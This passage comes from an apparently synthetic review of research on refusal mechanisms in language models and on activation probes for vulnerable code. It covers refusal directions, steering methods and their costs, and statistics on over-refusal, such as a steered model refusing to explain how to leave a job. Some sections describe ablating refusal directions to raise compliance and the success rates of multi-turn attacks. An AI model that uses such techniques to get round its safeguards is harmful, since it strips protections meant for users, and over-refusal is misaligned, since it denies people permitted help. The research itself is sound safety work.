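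Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found much lower similarities. Abstention includes requests for clarification as well as refusals, and they studied three causes of it: ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and conflict with human values. For each cause, they built 64 pairs of prompts that differ only in the critical phrase. For example, "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous, but specifying the 2006 film makes it clear.

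In Qwen3-4B, the most effective directions for each cause had low similarity: 0.19 between missing knowledge and human values, 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and human values. These values are not negligible, because two random directions in the model's 2,560-dimensional activation space would typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude.

Even with this slight overlap, steering along one direction could affect abstention in other categories. The directions for missing knowledge and human values each affected abstention for both of the other causes. The ambiguity direction affected abstention from missing knowledge but not safety refusals. In one example, the model was asked who played Susie Trenton in a film. The unaltered model did not recall such a character and expressed uncertainty, but after the human-values direction was subtracted,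 it named a fictitious actress. A developer who reduces refusals to make a model more helpful could therefore also get more made-up answers.

Differences in method probably explain much of the gap between similarities of 0.19 and 0.70 or more. Son and colleagues matched the topics of the two kinds of refusal and compared directions within the same layer. Itai and colleagues took factual questions and harmful instructions from unrelated datasets, and their most effective directions came from different layers. The two studies also used different models. The cosine similarity between two refusal directions depends on all of these choices, so we can't use it to determine how many mechanisms there are.

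### Recognising harm and refusing

Safety refusals may themselves involve two steps, with the model first representing a request as harmful and then refusing it. These steps are hard to tell apart because they usually occur together. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated them by examining harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

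They worked with Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B, and read activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the chat template. At each position they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused (m₁) and for harmless requests that it answered (m₀). They then scored the activation x of each mistake by

s = cos(x, m₁) − cos(x, m₀)

which is positive if the activation is more similar to the harmful, refused requests. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model went on to answer had mostly positive scores, and harmless ones that it went on to refuse had mostly negative scores. The activations there were grouped by harm. At the last token of the template the signs were reversed, so the activations were grouped by whether the model would refuse. In Llama-2 the reversal appeared only in later layers.

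A model can therefore refuse a harmless request even though its activations a few tokens earlier represented the request as harmless. In such cases, over-refusal seems to come from the step between the two representations.

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama-2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3, the highest refusal rates were 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, though the harmfulness direction was much weaker in the other two models. Since both directions could cause refusals, ordinary steering could not show whether they represented different things.

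The researchers therefore devised a reply-inversion test. They gave the model a request such as "how to kill the lights in my room", asked whether the request could cause harm, and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The unaltered model should reply "No" to this harmless request. Adding the harmfulness direction made it start to reply "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left the reply at "No". With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

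The two directions thus had opposite effects in the same task, which is much stronger evidence that they are distinct than their low similarity is. The distinction also matters for interpreting Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction. They usually took it from the last template token, where activations reflect whether the model will refuse more than whether the prompt is harmful, but the direction's response to harmful prompts in base models suggests that it represents some of both.

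The harm representation also misses some harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues used the harm score at the end of the request, averaged over layers, as a classifier. It labelled 78.5 to 100% of the wrongly refused harmless requests as harmless. Of the harmful requests that the models had answered, it flagged 94% in Llama-2 but only 59% in Llama-3 and 55% in Qwen2. In the missed cases, the activations did not represent the request as harmful, so the step from harm to refusal was not the only point of failure.

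Both kinds of failure appear across languages. Models refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages with little training data, and *Minionese* examines why in 18 languages, using 385 harmful requests and a matched harmless version of each. Probes trained on each language separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of at least 0.85 in the 13 languages with the most data. In several of these languages, the models still complied often, and their activations aligned too weakly with the refusal direction. In some of the five languages with the least data, the probes approached chance in late layers, so the harm was barely represented there.

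*Minionese* takes the refusal direction from English prompts. It cites earlier work which found that languages covered by safety training share a single refusal direction, and that harmful and harmless prompts are often less cleanly separated in languages other than English. A weak projection onto the English direction could still mean that refusal has a somewhat different direction in another language. The results are consistent with a gap between recognising harm and refusing, but alone they do not prove that this gap causes the missing refusals.

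### When the model writes its reasoning first

In the chat models discussed so far, several reasons for refusing seem to feed a partly shared signal, which must take effect by the first word of the answer. Reasoning models write a chain of thought first, so the decision to refuse can form before it, during it or at its end. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tried to locate this decision in four models with public weights. Two were small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained on its outputs. The others were Qwen3-8B, also distilled from a larger model, and GPT-OSS-20B.

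They collected 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, had each model write five chains of thought for each request, and sampled five answers from each chain. An automated evaluator scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. They then compared the standard deviation of all the scores for a request with the standard deviation among answers from the same chain. For instance, if one chain always led to refusal and another always led to compliance, the overall standard deviation would be 0.5 and the standard deviation within each chain would be zero.

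Fixing the chain of thought reduced the variation in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B the average standard deviation fell to 0.003, so the outcome was almost certain once the chain was complete. That model refused most requests anyway, which left little variation to explain.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then took 32 requests whose outcome clearly depended on the chain, cut the chains off after each sentence, and let the model continue. In the distilled Llama model, the first few sentences largely decided the outcome, and often the first sentence alone did. Openings with nearly the same meaning could consistently precede opposite outcomes, and the same openings had broadly similar effects in the other model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. This looks more like a learned association with certain phrasings than deliberation. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was settled gradually. OpenAI had trained that model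 to reason about safety policies in its chain of thought, whereas no such training is documented for the distilled models. The requests were selected because the chain mattered, so they do not show how often it does.

Keeping the chain of thought fixed also fixes much of the model's activations, because the model processes the same text again. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of the two in the distilled Llama model, using 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. When they steered the activations against refusal but kept the original chain of thought, the model still refused 61 of the requests. It refused 52 when they supplied a chain of thought written under steering but did not steer the activations. Refusal largely disappeared only when they changed both. Steering had a stronger effect when the model had no chain of thought,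 which indicates that the original reasoning also helped to maintain refusals.

So the written text carries part of the refusal signal and can restore it after a change to the activations. This may be why Yamaguchi and colleagues found ablation less reliable in reasoning models than in chat models. Ablation increased compliance in all four reasoning models, but it typically also reduced their performance on reasoning benchmarks by 5 to 30%. One of the four was GPT-OSS-20B, where a partial effect is compatible with the separate finding that no single direction removes refusal.

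Itai and colleagues found that steering abstention had nearly the same effects in Qwen3-4B with and without a chain of thought. Across settings, the correlation between the two modes was 0.94 for abstention on questions that called for it and 0.93 for mistaken abstention. This result need not conflict with the other findings, because the model generated its chain of thought under steering, so the text could change along with the activations. For example, after the researchers added the ambiguity direction, the chain of thought included a remark that a question was ambiguous, and the final answer was a request for clarification.

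It is still unclear which parts of the chain of thought affect whether the model refuses. In a sample, Yang and colleagues noticed that the original chains emphasised ethical reasons for refusing, while those written under steering left them out. They did not test whether removing the ethical passages would change the outcome, so the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that make it refuse.

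## Can steering produce the right refusals, and at what cost?

A developer whose model answers too many harmful requests can retrain it, but retraining is expensive and may change unrelated behaviour. Steering seems cheaper because it leaves the weights unchanged. To work as a safeguard, it has to make the model refuse more harmful requests without making it refuse harmless ones too.

### Why a constant push raises both kinds of refusal

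Suppose that a model refuses whenever the projection of its activation x onto a refusal direction r exceeds a threshold t. If r has length one, adding αr raises every projection by α. The model then refuses when

x·r + α > t, or equivalently x·r > t − α

In this simplified picture, steering has the same effect as lowering the threshold and never changes the ranking of requests. Suppose the threshold is 5, four harmful requests have projections of 8, 6, 4 and 3, and four harmless ones have projections of 3.5, 2, 1 and 0. The unaltered model refuses two of the harmful requests. With α = 1.2, it also refuses the harmful request at 4, without refusing any harmless ones. Refusing the last harmful request requires α above 2, which also makes the model refuse the harmless request at 3.5.

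Weak steering can have no side effects, but stronger steering causes over-refusal as soon as the two groups overlap. This fits the earlier comparison of 11 kinds of refusal, where correct and mistaken refusals rose together whichever direction the researchers used.

Steering can cause mistaken refusals even when it targets something other than refusal. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports an example in which researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B along a direction for "self-awareness". A user asked for the easiest way to "sever my employment with a company". The unaltered model suggested reviewing the contract and giving formal notice, but the steered model refused to help. It still refused when the researchers used an optimised version of the vector.

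### Turning up one SAE feature

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to use steering as a safeguard in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They studied Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that already had extensive safety training, and trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 24,576 features on the activations after its sixth layer. They then gave the model a single harmful prompt, a request for a Molotov cocktail manual, and found 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal.

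To see which of these features affected refusal, they fixed each one in turn at a value of 12 and ran the model on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe requests, some disguised. Feature 22373 had the largest effect, raising refusals of unsafe prompts from about 58% without steering to 97%.

Fixing a feature at a constant value is called clamping. The researchers kept the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so clamping amounted to

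x′ = x + (c − f)d

where d is the feature's direction, f its natural strength and c the chosen value. If the feature is already at 9, clamping it to 12 adds only 3 units. If it is inactive, clamping adds the full 12. The push is therefore strongest on text that gives the model the least reason to refuse.

On the full WildGuard test, clamping at 10 raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 58% to 91% and refusals of safe prompts from 6% to 41%. Clamping at 12 raised the refusal rates to 96% and 68%. Both settings increased refusals of safe prompts by more percentage points than refusals of unsafe ones. When an attacking model had up to ten turns to obtain harmful content, clamping at 12 lowered the attacker's average success rate from 56% to 33%, though a system prompt about safety lowered it to 29%.

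Over-refusal matters more than it appears to from these percentages, because most requests are harmless. If 1 request in 100 were harmful and the WildGuard rates applied, clamping at 10 would prevent about 32 more harmful answers per 10,000 requests, but the model would also refuse about 3,400 more harmless requests. Everyday requests are less confusing than WildGuard's safe prompts, so the actual increase in wrongful refusals would be smaller, but it would have to be about a hundred times smaller to equal the number of harmful answers prevented.

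The choice of feature partly explains the refusals of safe prompts. O'Brien and colleagues selected the feature that most increased refusals of unsafe prompts, which favours features that increase refusals indiscriminately. The second-ranked feature, clamped at 12, raised refusals of unsafe prompts by 21 points and refusals of safe prompts by only 13. Clamping both features at 12 made the model refuse 99% of unsafe prompts and 90% of safe ones.

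Steering also made the model worse at unrelated tasks. With feature 22373 set to 10, accuracy fell from 69% to 59% on MMLU and from 83% to 70% on GSM8K. At 12, accuracy was 36% on both. The researchers found no refusals in the benchmark responses, so the drop came from wrong answers. On MMLU, for example, the model strongly favored answer C.

The SAE's reconstruction errors don't explain the loss, since running the model on unclamped reconstructions lowered its MMLU score by only about two points and slightly improved its performance in mathematics. The loss also wasn't specific to refusal. Amplifying a feature for Western philosophy sometimes reduced accuracy even further, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Steering Llama 3.1 8B with a different refusal feature produced the same kind of trade-off.

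O'Brien and colleagues also tried multiplying the feature's natural value instead of setting it to a fixed value, hoping not to affect prompts without a refusal signal. Small multiples had little effect on general performance, but large ones again sharply reduced MMLU accuracy. Steering only when a request appeared unsafe was a more promising idea.

### Steering only when a request qualifies

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) had already proposed such a method, known as CAST. It uses two vectors. A condition vector c represents a class of requests, such as harmful ones, and a behaviour vector v pushes the model towards refusal. While the model processes the prompt, CAST measures how closely the activation x at one layer aligns with c. If c has length one, this cosine similarity is

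g = x·c / ‖x‖

CAST compares g with a threshold θ and then sets

x′ = x + αv if g > θ, and x′ = x otherwise

If the condition holds, CAST adds v at the chosen layers for every token of the answer. For example, let c = (1, 0) and θ = 0.5. A request with activation (3, 4) has length 5 and g = 0.6, which is above θ, so CAST steers the model. A request with activation (1.4, 4.8) also has length 5, but its g is 0.28, which is below θ, so CAST does not steer the model.

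The first vector acts as a gate that determines which requests the second is applied to. Shifting only some requests can change their ranking along the refusal direction, which adding the same vector to every request cannot do. Whether the model refuses the right requests then depends on how well the gate classifies them.

According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which uses CAST as a comparison method, researchers set the gate by searching for the layer and threshold that best separate harmful from harmless training prompts, and for the side of the threshold on which harmful prompts lie. They search only early layers, where CAST's developers had found the most reliable signals. The gate runs only while the model processes the prompt, so it adds little computation but cannot react if a harmless-looking prompt leads to a harmful answer.

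CAST's developers claim that it preserves a model's usefulness but warn that the method is highly sensitive to its settings. Even when the gate classifies a request correctly, an imperfect behaviour vector can fail to produce a refusal.

*AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that every model in its experiments scored 0% with CAST on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the gate opened and the model refused to solve them. The gate had been fitted to separate harmful prompts from a particular set of harmless ones, and mathematics apparently resembled neither. *AlphaSteer* presents a competing method, and a better-tuned gate might have done better, but the result shows that a gate can badly misclassify unfamiliar requests.

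O'Brien and colleagues used a separate language model as their gate, a 7-billion-parameter classifier from WildGuard's creators. When it classified a prompt as safe, Phi-3 Mini ran without the SAE, which avoided much of the damage to general performance. Refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts rose by 28 points instead of 38, because the classifier missed some of them. It might miss more on other data, since its creators also built the test set. A developer with a good classifier could instead decline every prompt it flags. O'Brien and colleagues suggest saving steering for borderline prompts, where the classifier has low confidence.

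Other methods vary the push continuously. AlphaSteer computes it from the activation itself:

x′ = x + λΔPx

Here P keeps only the part of x along directions in which harmless activations have almost no component, so the steering term is close to zero for requests similar to the harmless examples. The matrix Δ is fitted to map what remains of a harmful request's activation to a refusal direction, and λ sets the strength. AdaSteer, a related method, adds two vectors, one that promotes refusal and one that counteracts it, and calculates the strength of each from the request's position along two directions.

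### Collateral damage near a repaired failure

If a model answers a harmful request it should refuse, a developer may want to correct only that failure. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested how precisely steering can do this. They ran eight models with public weights on about 15,000 harmful prompts and collected 400 hand-checked cases, 50 per model, in which the model had given a usable harmful answer.

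For every failure, they had another language model write 29 related prompts. Nineteen were harmful variants of the original prompt, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings. Five were harmless prompts with the same structure as the original, and five were harmless prompts that reused its alarming words. A good repair should make the model refuse the original and its harmful variants but still answer the ten harmless prompts.

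The researchers compared four methods on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Gemma families. Before steering, the models refused an average of 30% of the harmful prompts and under 2% of the harmless ones. Constant steering raised refusals to 90% of the harmful prompts, but also to 48% of the harmless ones. The models refused an average of 73% of the harmful prompts and 20% of the harmless ones with CAST, 85% and 17% with AdaSteer, and 80% and 10% with AlphaSteer.

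Making the push depend on the request therefore prevented most of the mistaken refusals that a constant push caused. In Llama 3.1 8B, the mistaken refusals that remained with AlphaSteer were mostly of harmless prompts that shared the harmful original's structure rather than its words. In Gemma 3 4B, CAST more often caused refusals of harmless prompts that shared the original's words.

Much of this did not show up in MMLU scores. With CAST, Llama's score fell by only 0.07 points, although the share of harmless related prompts it answered fell by 26 points. AlphaSteer, by contrast, caused the fewest mistaken refusals on average but lowered the four models' MMLU scores by 7 points, against about 1 for CAST. A developer who looked at only one of these measures would therefore choose a different method depending on which one it was.

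The harmless prompts in PatchBench are deliberately close to harmful ones, so a 20% refusal rate on them does not mean a model would refuse a fifth of ordinary requests. The researchers also tuned all four methods on the same kinds of prompts as those in the test, which gave the methods an advantage. Measurement error is probably a smaller problem. The automatic classifier that identified refusals agreed with human annotators on 93% of a sample, and the average ranking of the methods hardly changed when a different model wrote the related prompts.

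The ranking changed in a much larger model, Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion parameters. With a constant push, the model still answered 95% of the harmless prompts, about the same as with CAST and far more than the 75% with AlphaSteer. But the constant push raised refusals of harmful prompts to only 62%, compared with 80% for AlphaSteer. Results from small models are therefore a poor guide to which method will suit a larger one, at least with these settings.

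### Choosing a direction without reading the answers

Steering also needs a suitable refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues chose theirs partly by testing for typical refusal words at the start of an answer. This test is unreliable for a model that seldom refuses or refuses in unusual wording, and it cannot separate harmful from harmless requests if the model refuses everything.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, replaced it with a test on activations. Their candidates are again differences in means, taken at the last five template tokens in every layer. They then find the tenth of the layers in which harmful and harmless prompts have the least similar activations, and evaluate each candidate there. Let a be the average activation on harmless prompts and b the average on harmful ones. Adding the candidate on harmless prompts changes a to a₊, and ablating it on harmful prompts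 changes b to b₋. The score is

score = cos(a₊, b) + cos(b₋, a)

A candidate's score is high if it makes harmless prompts look harmful inside the model and harmful prompts look harmless. Siu and colleagues exclude some candidates, much as Arditi and colleagues do, and then choose the one with the highest score.

In eight chat models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, this procedure was generally competitive with the test based on refusal words. Siu and colleagues also report that it found usable directions in models with poor safety behaviour, and that steering with these directions made the models' answers safer with a minimal increase in false refusals.

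That makes COSMIC useful where steering is most needed, but its score measures resemblance to harmful prompts rather than refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that a model can represent a prompt as harmful and still answer it. The method probably requires a model that has learned some tendency to refuse, because without refusal training the direction might have nothing to trigger. Choosing a better direction doesn't remove the trade-off of a constant push, but the trade-off will be milder if harmful and harmless requests overlap less along that direction.

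### Learning the push from written principles

In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) first used contrasts between refused and successful attacks, but the results transferred poorly to new attacks. They then trained without any harmful requests, on about 18,000 documents that Claude Opus 5 wrote based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of the values it wants its models to have. The documents were conversations about difficult decisions and stories about AI characters that follow those values.

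They used these documents to train two kinds of small add-on while keeping the model's own weights fixed. The first is a low-rank adapter, a compact correction to some of the weight matrices. The second changes the activations:

x′ = x + α·ReLU(w·x + b)·v

Training adjusts w, b and v so that the model predicts the documents better. The push along v is zero when w·x + b is negative and grows with that sum otherwise, so the add-on has its own gradual gate.

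An add-on trained this way also absorbs the style of the documents. To remove the style, Lowet and Kurzeja trained a second add-on using similar documents based on a handbook about careful work, which contained no ethical principles. The constitutional adapter is the effect of the first add-on minus that of the second.

The main tests used Qwen3.5-4B. Two kinds of multi-turn attack succeeded 97% of the time on the unaltered model. Adapters of either kind reduced that rate by about 30 percentage points on average, while plain steering with a difference-in-means refusal direction reduced it by about 8. Most attacks still succeeded with the adapters. On simpler, single-prompt attacks, plain steering did about as well as the adapters.

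The adapters and plain steering each increased refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points on average across two test sets, but the increase varied widely between training runs. The unaltered model refused 5% of the questions in XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. Six adapters, three of each kind, raised that rate by 7 to 35 points. Adapters of the same kind differed only in their random seed, so a developer would have to test each trained adapter before using it.

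The adapters had little effect on general knowledge and mathematics but made the model worse at coding and using software tools. The unaltered model solved 46% of tasks on a coding benchmark. The low-rank adapters lowered that score by about 21 points and the activation-based ones by about 8. Both kinds reduced scores by 13 to 14 points on a test of whether the model called tools correctly. Plain steering caused no clear loss on either test. The effects in three other model families were somewhat smaller and more variable.

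Developers can change an adapter's strength while the model is in use. Lowet and Kurzeja suggest that a provider could raise the strength for a user whose conversation looks suspicious, which would limit the extra refusals to a few sessions. As with CAST, this would depend on identifying the right sessions.

### Gains and costs side by side

The table shows changes from the unaltered model in percentage points. Figures are comparable only within one source, because each source used different prompts, models and ways of judging refusals. In the rows from Canesse and colleagues, the model column refers to the average of the four smaller models. The safety gain is the increase in refusals of harmful prompts, except in the last three rows, where it is the decrease in the success rate of multi-turn attacks.

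| Source | Method | Model | Safety gain | Over-refusal | Capability loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | SAE feature at 10 | Phi-3 Mini | 32 | 35 | MMLU 10, GSM8K 13 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | SAE feature at 12 | Phi-3 Mini | 38 | 62 | MMLU 33, GSM8K 47 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | SAE feature at 2.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 9 | MMLU 9, GSM8K 18 |
| Canesse and colleagues | Constant push | Four-model average | 60 | 47 | MMLU 16 |
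| Canesse and colleagues | CAST | Four-model average | 42 | 18 | MMLU 1 |
| Canesse and colleagues | AdaSteer | Four-model average | 55 | 15 | MMLU 6 |
| Canesse and colleagues | AlphaSteer | Four-model average | 49 | 9 | MMLU 7 |
| Lowet and Kurzeja | Plain refusal steering | Qwen3.5-4B | 8 | 10–18 | Coding 2, tools 1 (within error) |
| Lowet and Kurzeja | Low-rank adapter | Qwen3.5-4B | 30 | 10–18 | Coding 21, tools 14 |
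| Lowet and Kurzeja | Activation-based adapter | Qwen3.5-4B | 30 | 10–18 | Coding 8, tools 13 |

Constant steering lowered the MMLU scores of Canesse and colleagues' models by 16 points, while plain steering lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score by only half a point in Lowet and Kurzeja's study. The two studies used different models and vectors, and they also chose the steering strength differently. Canesse and colleagues sought as many refusals as possible without badly degrading the answers, whereas Lowet and Kurzeja accepted a weaker defence to keep the increase in over-refusal on XSTest to about 10 points. Much of the damage attributed to steering may therefore come from the strength researchers choose.

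## Can activations reveal vulnerable code and help prevent it?

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can exploit. For example, if a program pastes whatever a user types into a database query, an attacker can type a command that the database will run. This flaw, called SQL injection, is number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of software flaw. The usual fix is to pass the user's text to the database separately from the query, so that the database never treats it as a command.

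Language models often write code with security flaws. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) cites an audit that found at least one security weakness in 24 to 29% of Python and JavaScript snippets from AI assistants. Static analysers, which automatically search code for suspicious patterns without running it, raise many false alarms. Asking a language model whether code is vulnerable is also unreliable. In a study that Wiryadi cites, trivial edits such as renaming a variable reversed the verdicts of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 in 17 to 26% of cases.

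Researchers have used activations to judge whether existing code is vulnerable, to predict whether a model will write flawed code, and to steer the model towards safer code. This work concerns accidental flaws. Deliberately harmful code is a separate problem because its author may try to disguise it.

### Judging existing code

*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers about code with the information in their activations. It used SVEN, a collection of functions before and after security fixes, covering nine CWE types. When asked whether a function had a given flaw, three Qwen2.5-Coder models were right 40 to 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, even though the prompt described the flaw and included four examples. The researchers also trained a linear probe for each type on about 50 to 150 functions. The probes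 were 69% accurate in the 3B model, 79% in the 7B and 82% in the 14B.

Each of these probes targets one type of flaw, but someone reviewing new code rarely knows which type to expect. Wiryadi therefore trained a single probe per model and tested it on types of flaw absent from its training data. The motive was that outsiders can't read the activations of the most widely used coding agents, but a company could read those of an open-weight model while it reviews the agent's code.

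Wiryadi fitted probes to five models with 7 to 33 billion parameters, using Python functions from SVEN as training data and choosing the layer for each model by cross-validation. The functions had four types of flaw: SQL injection, command injection, cross-site scripting and path traversal, which lets a user reach files outside the permitted folder. On 152 other functions with the same types of flaw, the probes had an AUC of 0.77 to 0.85 and were 72 to 77% accurate. The same models' yes-or-no answers were 49 to 52% accurate.

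The main test used PatchEval, a set of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities from real projects. Wiryadi selected 234 Python cases of vulnerability types other than the four used in training. In 147 of them, developers had fixed the flaw by changing a single function, so the vulnerable and fixed versions were easy to compare. The probe scored each version separately, and Wiryadi counted how often the vulnerable one scored higher, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing.

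The table shows these win rates as percentages, with the number of vulnerabilities in brackets. The last column gives the win rate of each model's own yes-or-no answer with the most successful prompt.

| Model | AUC, SVEN | Familiar types (169) | Unseen types, all (234) | Unseen types, one function (147) | Best prompt (147) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.85 | 75.9 | 66.4 | 61.2 | 57.8 |
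| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.82 | 79.8 | 69.4 | 66.2 | 56.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 0.84 | 64.5 | 61.6 | 60.8 | 44.7 |
| Devstral-Small | 0.77 | 67.1 | 64.7 | 66.9 | 53.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.79 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 63.4 | 56.2 |

On the 147 single-function cases, the probes ranked the vulnerable version above its fix 61 to 67% of the time. This is significantly better than guessing for every model, though the lower bounds of the 95% confidence intervals range from 53 to 59%. The probes must therefore have learned something more general than four specific mistakes. Probes on the two Qwen models still did about 10 points better on familiar types of mistake than on the full set of unseen ones, while probes on the other three models showed little difference.

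The comparison with prompting depends on how one reads the model's answer. Wiryadi asked each model for a verdict without examples, with examples, and after a chain of thought. The models gave the same written verdict for the vulnerable function and its fix in 72 to 97% of cases, and were right about both in only 1 to 13%. However, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" differed slightly between the two versions, so they could be used to rank them. With a chain of thought, this ranking was correct 45 to 58% of the time.

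The probe had a higher win rate than every prompt in every model, but its lead over each model's best prompt was statistically significant only for DeepSeek-Coder 33B, which often failed to give a verdict. There is therefore strong evidence that activations contain more information than the written verdict, but weaker evidence that they contain more than the answer probabilities after reasoning.

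Wiryadi's result is also limited to Python. In preliminary runs, the probes were at chance on types of flaw that occur mainly in C and C++, and it is unclear whether the language, the amount of data or the type of flaw was responsible. Activations do contain some information about such flaws. Yu and colleagues' probes averaged 79% accuracy across nine types of flaw, five of which occur mostly in C. If the probes for those five had been at chance, the average could not have reached 79% even with perfect scores on the other four.

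*REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026) presents a vulnerability detector for C and C++ that is meant to check each function as soon as a coding agent has finished writing it. REVA puts the completed function in a prompt with findings from a static analyser, information about the code that calls the function and a description of where an attacker might supply input. A language model processes this prompt without writing an answer, and a small probe computes a risk score from the model's activations for the function's tokens at four layers. The probe uses its own attention mechanism to give some tokens more weight than others.

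The researchers trained the probe on 3,789 pairs of vulnerable and harmless functions from PrimeVul, a dataset with 121 CWE types, and tested it on 435 later pairs. It was 59 to 60% accurate with three recent open-weight models, 7 to 9 percentage points above the models' direct verdicts on the same prompt. The strongest competing detector, which has a language model reason about the code over several calls, was 59.2% accurate with the best of the three models, but it took about six minutes per function, compared with about a second for REVA.

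Replacing the probe's attention with a plain average over tokens lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, so the evidence of a flaw probably lies in a few tokens. Wiryadi's cross-validation supports this, since it favoured probes that take the largest value of each coordinate across tokens over probes that average them. The added context made no significant difference on PrimeVul, whose functions are short.

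### Leakage and surface style

Code is especially prone to leakage, the overlap of test data with training data, because programmers copy functions between projects and a single security patch often makes the same change in several places. In a paired dataset, identifying the project does not by itself help a probe, because each project contributes as many vulnerable functions as fixed ones. But a probe trained on one of several nearly identical vulnerable functions may correctly classify another in the test set without having learned anything about security.

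Wiryadi guarded against this by assigning every project entirely to training or entirely to testing. Yu and colleagues divided the functions of each type at random and do not mention grouping them by project, so their accuracies may be inflated. Leakage is unlikely to account for all of their result, since Wiryadi's probes still reached 72 to 77% on part of the same dataset. Lbath and Amini measured the effect directly and found that cross-validation accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.7 points when no project appeared in both training and test folds. Accuracy with their best model fell more on the newer code in the test set, from 66.2% in cross-validation to 60.0%.

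Separating projects cannot prevent leakage from the language model's own training data, which may have included a public vulnerability, its fix and the security notice about it. The model's activations and written verdicts could then both reflect memory of the case. The comparison between probe and prompt may therefore still hold, but both could do worse on new code. Lbath and Amini plan to test REVA on vulnerabilities that became public after each model's training data ended.

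A probe can also succeed by detecting style. Security fixes often add an input check or replace an old function with a newer one, so fixed code may be longer and look more careful. Wiryadi did not report how often the shorter version of a function is the vulnerable one. Without that baseline, it is hard to know how much of the 61 to 67% reflects security.

Lbath and Amini's results for pairs of vulnerable and patched code offer a partial check. With their best model, REVA labelled both versions correctly in 22.3% of pairs and got both wrong in 2.3%. In the other three-quarters, it gave both versions the same label. So the probe usually responds to what the two versions share, such as their subject or general riskiness. When it separates them, it is right about ten times as often as it is wrong, so it has learned something about fixes. It is still unclear whether it has learned what makes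 code secure or what patched code tends to look like.

Summary scores can hide this problem. The F1 score combines the share of flaws that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. On a balanced set of pairs, a detector that flags every function has an F1 score of 0.67, while Wiryadi's probes scored 0.70 to 0.76. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) states the general problem in its title.

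A cleaner experiment would use programs that differ only in the fault. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) creates such programs by mutation testing, which plants one small fault in working code. A similar test for security could replace a check with a harmless line of similar length, so that the vulnerable code looks as careful as the secure code.

Linear probes may also struggle because whether a line of code is dangerous often depends on another line. For example, passing text to a database may be safe only if the program has already checked that text. *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (2026) attributes the limits of linear vulnerability classifiers to models encoding flaws as relations of this kind. If so, a model may represent a flaw in a form that a single direction cannot capture.

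### How many alarms would be right?

Half of the functions in these tests are vulnerable. The share is much lower in ordinary code, so a flagged function there is less likely to be vulnerable. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 new functions (2%) are vulnerable, and that a detector flags 75% of the vulnerable functions (its sensitivity) and passes 75% of the others (its specificity).

The detector flags 150 of the 200 vulnerable functions and misses 50. It also flags a quarter of the 9,800 sound functions, which adds 2,450 false alarms. Of its 2,600 alarms, 150 are right, or about 6%. In general, the share of correct alarms is

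ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − c))

where p is the share of functions that are vulnerable, s is the sensitivity and c is the specificity.

This hypothetical detector is about as accurate as Wiryadi's probes were on familiar types of flaw. REVA's results on PrimeVul imply a sensitivity and a specificity of about 60% each. If those rates held in code where 2% of functions are vulnerable, only about 3% of flagged functions would be vulnerable, little better than the 2% expected from picking at random. For half of the flagged functions in the same code to be vulnerable, a detector with 75% sensitivity could flag no more than about 1.5% of the safe functions.

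A weak detector can still help decide which functions to check first. In the example, a team with time to review 2,600 functions would find 150 flaws by checking those the detector flagged and about 52 by choosing at random. Lbath and Amini intend to use REVA this way, passing only the riskiest functions to a slower and more expensive detector.

Such a system needs a threshold for what counts as risky, which Wiryadi's win rates do not provide. They show that a vulnerable function tends to score higher than its own fix, but a reviewer of new code has no fixed version to compare it with. A sound function that handles passwords might score higher than a flawed one that formats dates. Wiryadi describes a calibrated detector as the main step still needed before deployment.

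### Predicting flaws from the prompt

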